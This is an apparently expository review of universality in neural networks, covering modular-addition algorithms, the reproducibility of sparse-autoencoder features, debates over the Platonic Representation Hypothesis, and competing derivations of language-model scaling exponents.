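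### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Addition on a clock face is simpler than reordering objects, but it produced a similar dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which amounts to using a clock with 59 hours. The networks placed the numbers around one or more circles. Some then appeared to add angles, as in the worked example above, and Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Clock. Others used what they called the Pizza algorithm, which averages the positions of a and b and finds the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the logits for a candidate c are proportional to

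Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in that network's logits, against 75 per cent for the Clock formula. This network had constant attention, meaning it could not adjust the weight given to each input. A standard transformer behaved more like a Clock. Changes in width or attention strength could switch networks abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

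*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the exact theorem, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. In a trained network, a neuron typically responds to one frequency, which sets how the numbers are spaced around a circle. The neuron fires for a run of neighbouring numbers on that circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer is consistent with all the frequencies.

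They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only as the logarithm of n, the number of hours on the clock. For n = 59, their formula implies that five random frequencies have a 90 per cent chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than a tenth of its own logit. For n = 5,900, nine are enough. The counts in trained Clock, Pizza and plain networks also grew roughly logarithmically. However, a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (the step that turns each number into a vector) uses all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, in line with He and colleagues' proof. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer greatly reduces the count, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

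Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency and examined each group's inputs. In both kinds of network, the inputs formed the same two-dimensional disc, with coordinates cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. The networks they examined included two that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In a plain network that receives the two embeddings side by side, the inputs instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The disc is a linear projection of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean learning either one shared shape or a projection of it.

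Networks that start from the same disc can still produce uncertain outputs on different inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct logits depended on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network scored 0.85, so the Pizza network's correct logits depended more on that distance.

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which networks can match: their outputs, the steps of their algorithm, the information they represent, and their individual components. Networks that add perfectly modulo 59 match at the first level by definition but differ at the last, in their frequencies and neurons. The dispute is about the two levels in between, where researchers can often find a match between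 networks by describing them more abstractly.

A shared abstraction is informative only if a network could solve the task without fitting it. The logarithmic count of frequencies meets this condition because one type of network violates it. Approximate cosets are less informative. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron with a simple wave-shaped response will fire on one, so the label adds little once researchers know the response is a wave. Their conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group needs a definition strict enough that a network could fail to fit it. Projections of a shared shape need a similarly strict definition, because a projection can discard almost anything. Wu and colleagues' guarantees set a more demanding standard, since the explanation must contribute measurably to them. Even with a correct abstraction, someone who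 wants to edit a particular network still has to find that network's frequencies.

### Neurons and features in language models

Nobody can read a language model's whole algorithm from its weights, so researchers compare parts of one model with parts of another. Gurnee and colleagues used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which is the most favourable case for universality. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They subtracted the correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

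Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed (about 1.3 per cent), compared with 4.16 per cent in the small model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. These results are evidence against strong universality at the level of neurons. They are weaker evidence about features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a feature can be spread over many neurons.

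Researchers look for features directly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction is one feature. If autoencoders trained on two models find different features, the models may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided up similar activations differently. Researchers can isolate the second possibility by training several autoencoders on one model.

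Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, differing only in their random seed, shared 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful breakdown of a model's activations, but not a definitive list of the features the model uses. This is a problem for the periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues hoped for, because the features found depend partly on the autoencoder used to find them.

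Later estimates of how often features recur between training runs vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features matched between seeds in several other models. It counted two features as a match only when each was the other's closest counterpart. This rule probably does not explain the whole gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairing. The models and autoencoders also differed, so there is no single rate of agreement.

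Gerasimov and colleagues' average also combines two distinct groups of features. Many features returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and few fell in between. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Yet even these were not random, because they spanned nearly the same subspace, a limited set of dimensions within the activations, in each run. Only the axes within that subspace differed between runs.

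*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Researchers have matched autoencoder features across language models with different architectures, but the match rate between models is hard to interpret without the rate between autoencoders trained on the same model. If two such autoencoders share only 30 per cent of their features, a 30 per cent overlap between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Comparing whole subspaces would avoid part of this problem, because the result doesn't depend on which axes each autoencoder learns.

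## Measurements on trained models: shared representations and scaling exponents

Two models can arrange the same inputs in the same way even if none of their individual features match. Many researchers therefore compare how models represent whole collections of images or texts. Others test whether language models share a scaling exponent, which is closer to universality in physics because an exponent is a definite number.

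### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Yixuan Li and colleagues published their paper on convergent learning in 2015. That same year, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple learned map to connect the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another. The combined network still worked well, especially when they joined the two at an early layer.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends the idea of convergent learning to models trained on different kinds of data. Images and text both record parts of the same world, so Huh and colleagues expect capable models of either to learn the same statistical representation of it. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned images. For each image, they listed the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's representation, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's.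 The score is the average fraction of entries the two lists share, with each image matched to its caption.

Suppose each list has only two entries. If the vision model places a photograph of a dog closest to photographs of a wolf and a fox, and the language model places the dog's caption closest to the captions for the wolf and a bone, the lists share one of their two entries, so the dog's score is 0.5. A high average would show that two models agree on which things are most alike, but not that they agree on how far apart those things are or how to arrange things that have little in common.

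Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were also more alike. However, dozens of them were small networks trained on different image collections, some of them synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed because of their training images.

The comparison between vision and language used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. This is well above the score of about 0.01 expected for two unrelated models, though it means the lists shared fewer than two of their ten entries on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that part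 of the gap comes from what captions leave out.

They propose three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger model can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, whereas small models fall short in different ways. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, so large models are less likely to use their spare capacity to represent the same data in elaborate and different ways. All three predict that similarity grows with model size, so finding that trend does not show which ones are responsible.

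Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized case. A learner receives pairs of observations and must distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. It does best by representing observations a and b as vectors whose inner product equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and text, and both learners arrive at the same inner products. Real captions break this condition, since "a dog" fits millions of pictures. The prediction did roughly hold for colours. A layout based on which colours occur near each other in photographs resembled one based on language models' representations of colour words, and both resembled human colour perception.

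### Tests of representational similarity

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. A high score can indicate that the models share an overall geometry, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large models can also score well by chance. When the number of inputs is limited, the score expected by chance grows with the width of the networks. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

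To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random partner, recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They then counted only the amount by which two models' real score exceeded roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, regardless of the model's width. They concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

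*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After correction for chance, this overlap also generally rose with model size. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, and the same happened with neighbours.

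However, the tree is less global than it seems, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but no trend with model size has been established.

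Shi and colleagues also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA varies by layer and is highest where activations spread over many dimensions. When applied to the best score over all layers, the correction depends on the highest chance level in any layer, even if the best real match is in another layer. If this chance level rises faster with model size than the real score does, the corrected trend disappears or reverses.

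After correction, the rank correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but barely changed in Pythia. When Shi and colleagues instead corrected CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The evidence therefore neither establishes global convergence nor rules it out.

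The local evidence is also less secure than it first appeared. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before they compare models. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. The overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours per list, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384, because the ten nearest images are closer in a larger collection and matching them requires finer distinctions. Over the same range, however, the overlap rose from about 2 times the chance level to about 14 times. A score such as 0.16 therefore depends on the test as well as the models, unlike a critical exponent, which is a property of the system.

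Shuffling also cannot remove similarity that models have before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of them. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that architecture gives models a common starting point and training drives them apart. The size of the difference is uncertain, since they report CKA scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models elsewhere and do not reconcile these with 0.612 in the main text. Shared architecture is less likely to explain agreement between vision and language models, because untrained networks that receive pixels have little in common with those that receive words.

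Among the trained models, CKA was higher on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. This result fits poorly with the idea that models become alike because they represent reality correctly. Usama and Chang also found high similarity in the layers before a model's activations revealed whether it would answer correctly (0.875) and low similarity afterwards (0.274). If this pattern holds, findings about how a model encodes its input should carry over to other models more often than findings about how it reaches an answer.

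### Predicting the data exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two properties of a language model's training text to predict how fast the model's loss falls with more data. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The other is how quickly a perfect predictor's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) falls as the predictor sees more of the preceding text. Both declines roughly follow power laws.

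In TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest correlation between tokens n apart falls as n^(−0.88). Random sampling noise in a training set of D tokens falls as D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds this noise, so the longest useful context grows as D^(1/1.76), or about D^0.57. Doubling that length requires about 3.4 times as much text.

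The entropy-decay exponent is 0.325, so a perfect predictor with n tokens of context has an entropy above the long-context limit by an amount proportional to n^(−0.325). Substituting D^0.57 for n makes the excess loss proportional to D^(−0.185). In general,

data exponent = entropy-decay exponent / (2 × correlation-decay exponent).

This assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach well, so that most of the remaining loss comes from context beyond that reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss approached its limit faster than the formula requires.

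For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the entropy-decay exponent is 0.265 and the correlation-decay exponent is 0.94. Together they give a data exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025, compared with 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on each dataset, and the loss curves were consistent with these values.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the theory at each context length separately. For TinyStories, the theory predicts that the loss curves for every context length n will coincide if the loss is multiplied by n^0.325 and the amount of data is divided by n^1.76. The curves nearly coincided, and the match grew visibly worse when they moved either exponent well away from its measured value. One LLaMA-style model was an exception, with its curves matching best at a correlation-decay exponent of 0.6 to 0.7. Physicists use the same kind of curve collapse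 to test critical exponents, and it is much less likely to occur by accident than a single straight line.

The prediction still relies partly on neural networks, because nobody can count how often every long passage occurs. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated the entropy from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent estimates, which suggests that the exponent is a property of the text. But the useful contexts in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept 100,000 or more.

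Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures form a universality class, in which every model has the same scaling exponent on a given dataset. Within this class, the exponent would depend on the dataset, and the choice of architecture would be largely irrelevant. Shallow networks and kernel methods would fall outside the class because they rely on fixed features.

### The case for fixed exponents

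Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the details of the data are irrelevant as well. In their formula, the loss of a large, well-trained language model is

L = A/(training time)^(1/3) + B/width + C/depth + irreducible loss,

where training time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Data and architecture change the constants A, B and C but leave the exponents alone. Each exponent has its own mechanism:

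- **Training time, 1/3.** A function called softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. When one token is nearly certain, the model needs ever larger scores to approach the right probability, while the gradients that drive learning shrink. With an exponent of 1/3, the rate of improvement is proportional to the fourth power of the remaining loss, so each halving of the loss makes further progress 16 times slower.
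- **Width, 1.** A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/width.
- **Depth, 1.** Most layers make similar small corrections to the same estimate. If their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/depth. Layers that instead traced out a smooth process step by step would give an exponent of 3.

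Large models usually see each piece of text only once, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and the data exponent is also 1/3. The number of parameters is proportional to width² × depth. When width and depth are kept at their best ratio, each grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, which also gives a model-size exponent of 1/3.

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three families of models and then checked it by letting the exponents vary. In four of the eight Pythia models, the time exponent was between 0.31 and 0.37. The test of width and depth was weaker, because they fitted three constants to only six models. For 235 of the 245 data points from the Chinchilla experiments, the exponents were 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. The Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so Liu and Gore could test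 only the combined model-size exponent, which was 0.30 ± 0.01, and the data exponent, which was 0.349 ± 0.009.

These values are close to the predictions, but not close enough to count as equal in physics. The Farseer model-size exponent is below 1/3 by more than three times its quoted error. Liu and Gore also excluded 80 of the 404 Farseer data points and 10 of the Chinchilla ones as insufficiently trained. They fixed the exponents at their predicted values and chose the cut-offs that gave the smallest uncertainties, which may favour data that fit the prediction. All three families are transformers trained on large, general collections of text, so their agreement is weak evidence that very different data would give the same exponents.

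### Power laws without power-law data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) varied the data much more. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links. Each step moves to a neighbour of the current point, chosen uniformly at random. Nothing in these data follows a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. Yet the loss fell as a power of both data and model size, with average exponents of about 0.75 and 1.03 respectively. For data, the power-law fit had about 1/24 the error of the best exponential fit.

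Cagnetta and colleagues' formula cannot explain this result, because the walks have no correlation-decay exponent. A scaling law can therefore arise without power laws in the text, although they may still set the exponent where they exist. Liu and Gore's mechanism for the time exponent doesn't obviously apply either. It requires one or a few outcomes to be nearly certain, but a typical point in the walk has about 13 equally likely successors.

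Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. The simplest version kept only the probability of each token given the one before it, and the next versions were text generated by small transformers. The model-size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.55 and then 0.50, while the data exponent fell less, from 0.55 to 0.47 and then 0.46. On real web text, scaling the initial weights and learning rates differently, along with a few other changes to the set-up, lowered the model-size exponent from about 0.5 to 0.35. The exponents of these two-layer models therefore depend on both the data and the training method, but the models are too small to refute Liu and Gore's hypothesis about large ones.

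The predicted and measured data exponents imply very different returns from additional text:

| Source and setting | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the data-limited part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, prediction for WikiText | 0.141 | 136 times as much |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, prediction for TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Liu and Gore, prediction for large language models | 0.333 | 8 times |
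| Barkeshli and colleagues, two-layer models on web text | 0.51 | 3.9 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, random walks | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

Liu and Gore suggest that the first two predictions and their own describe different stages of training. In their account, a model early in training spreads probability over many tokens, so softmax has little effect and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later the model concentrates probability on a few tokens, and the exponent rises to 1/3. This is possible, but Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data instead of following one model over time, so "early" would have to mean "with little data".

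Differences in fitting method may explain some of the gap. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved one fitted exponent for Pythia. Liu and Gore include this term, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their power laws to the loss without subtracting it. The Chinchilla data are also less uniform than the small error on 0.34 implies, since the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately. A more direct test of Liu and Gore's suggestion would be to train models on a single kind of text, use the same fitting method throughout, and see whether the exponent rises from the value Cagnetta and colleagues predict to 1/3 as the amount of data grows.
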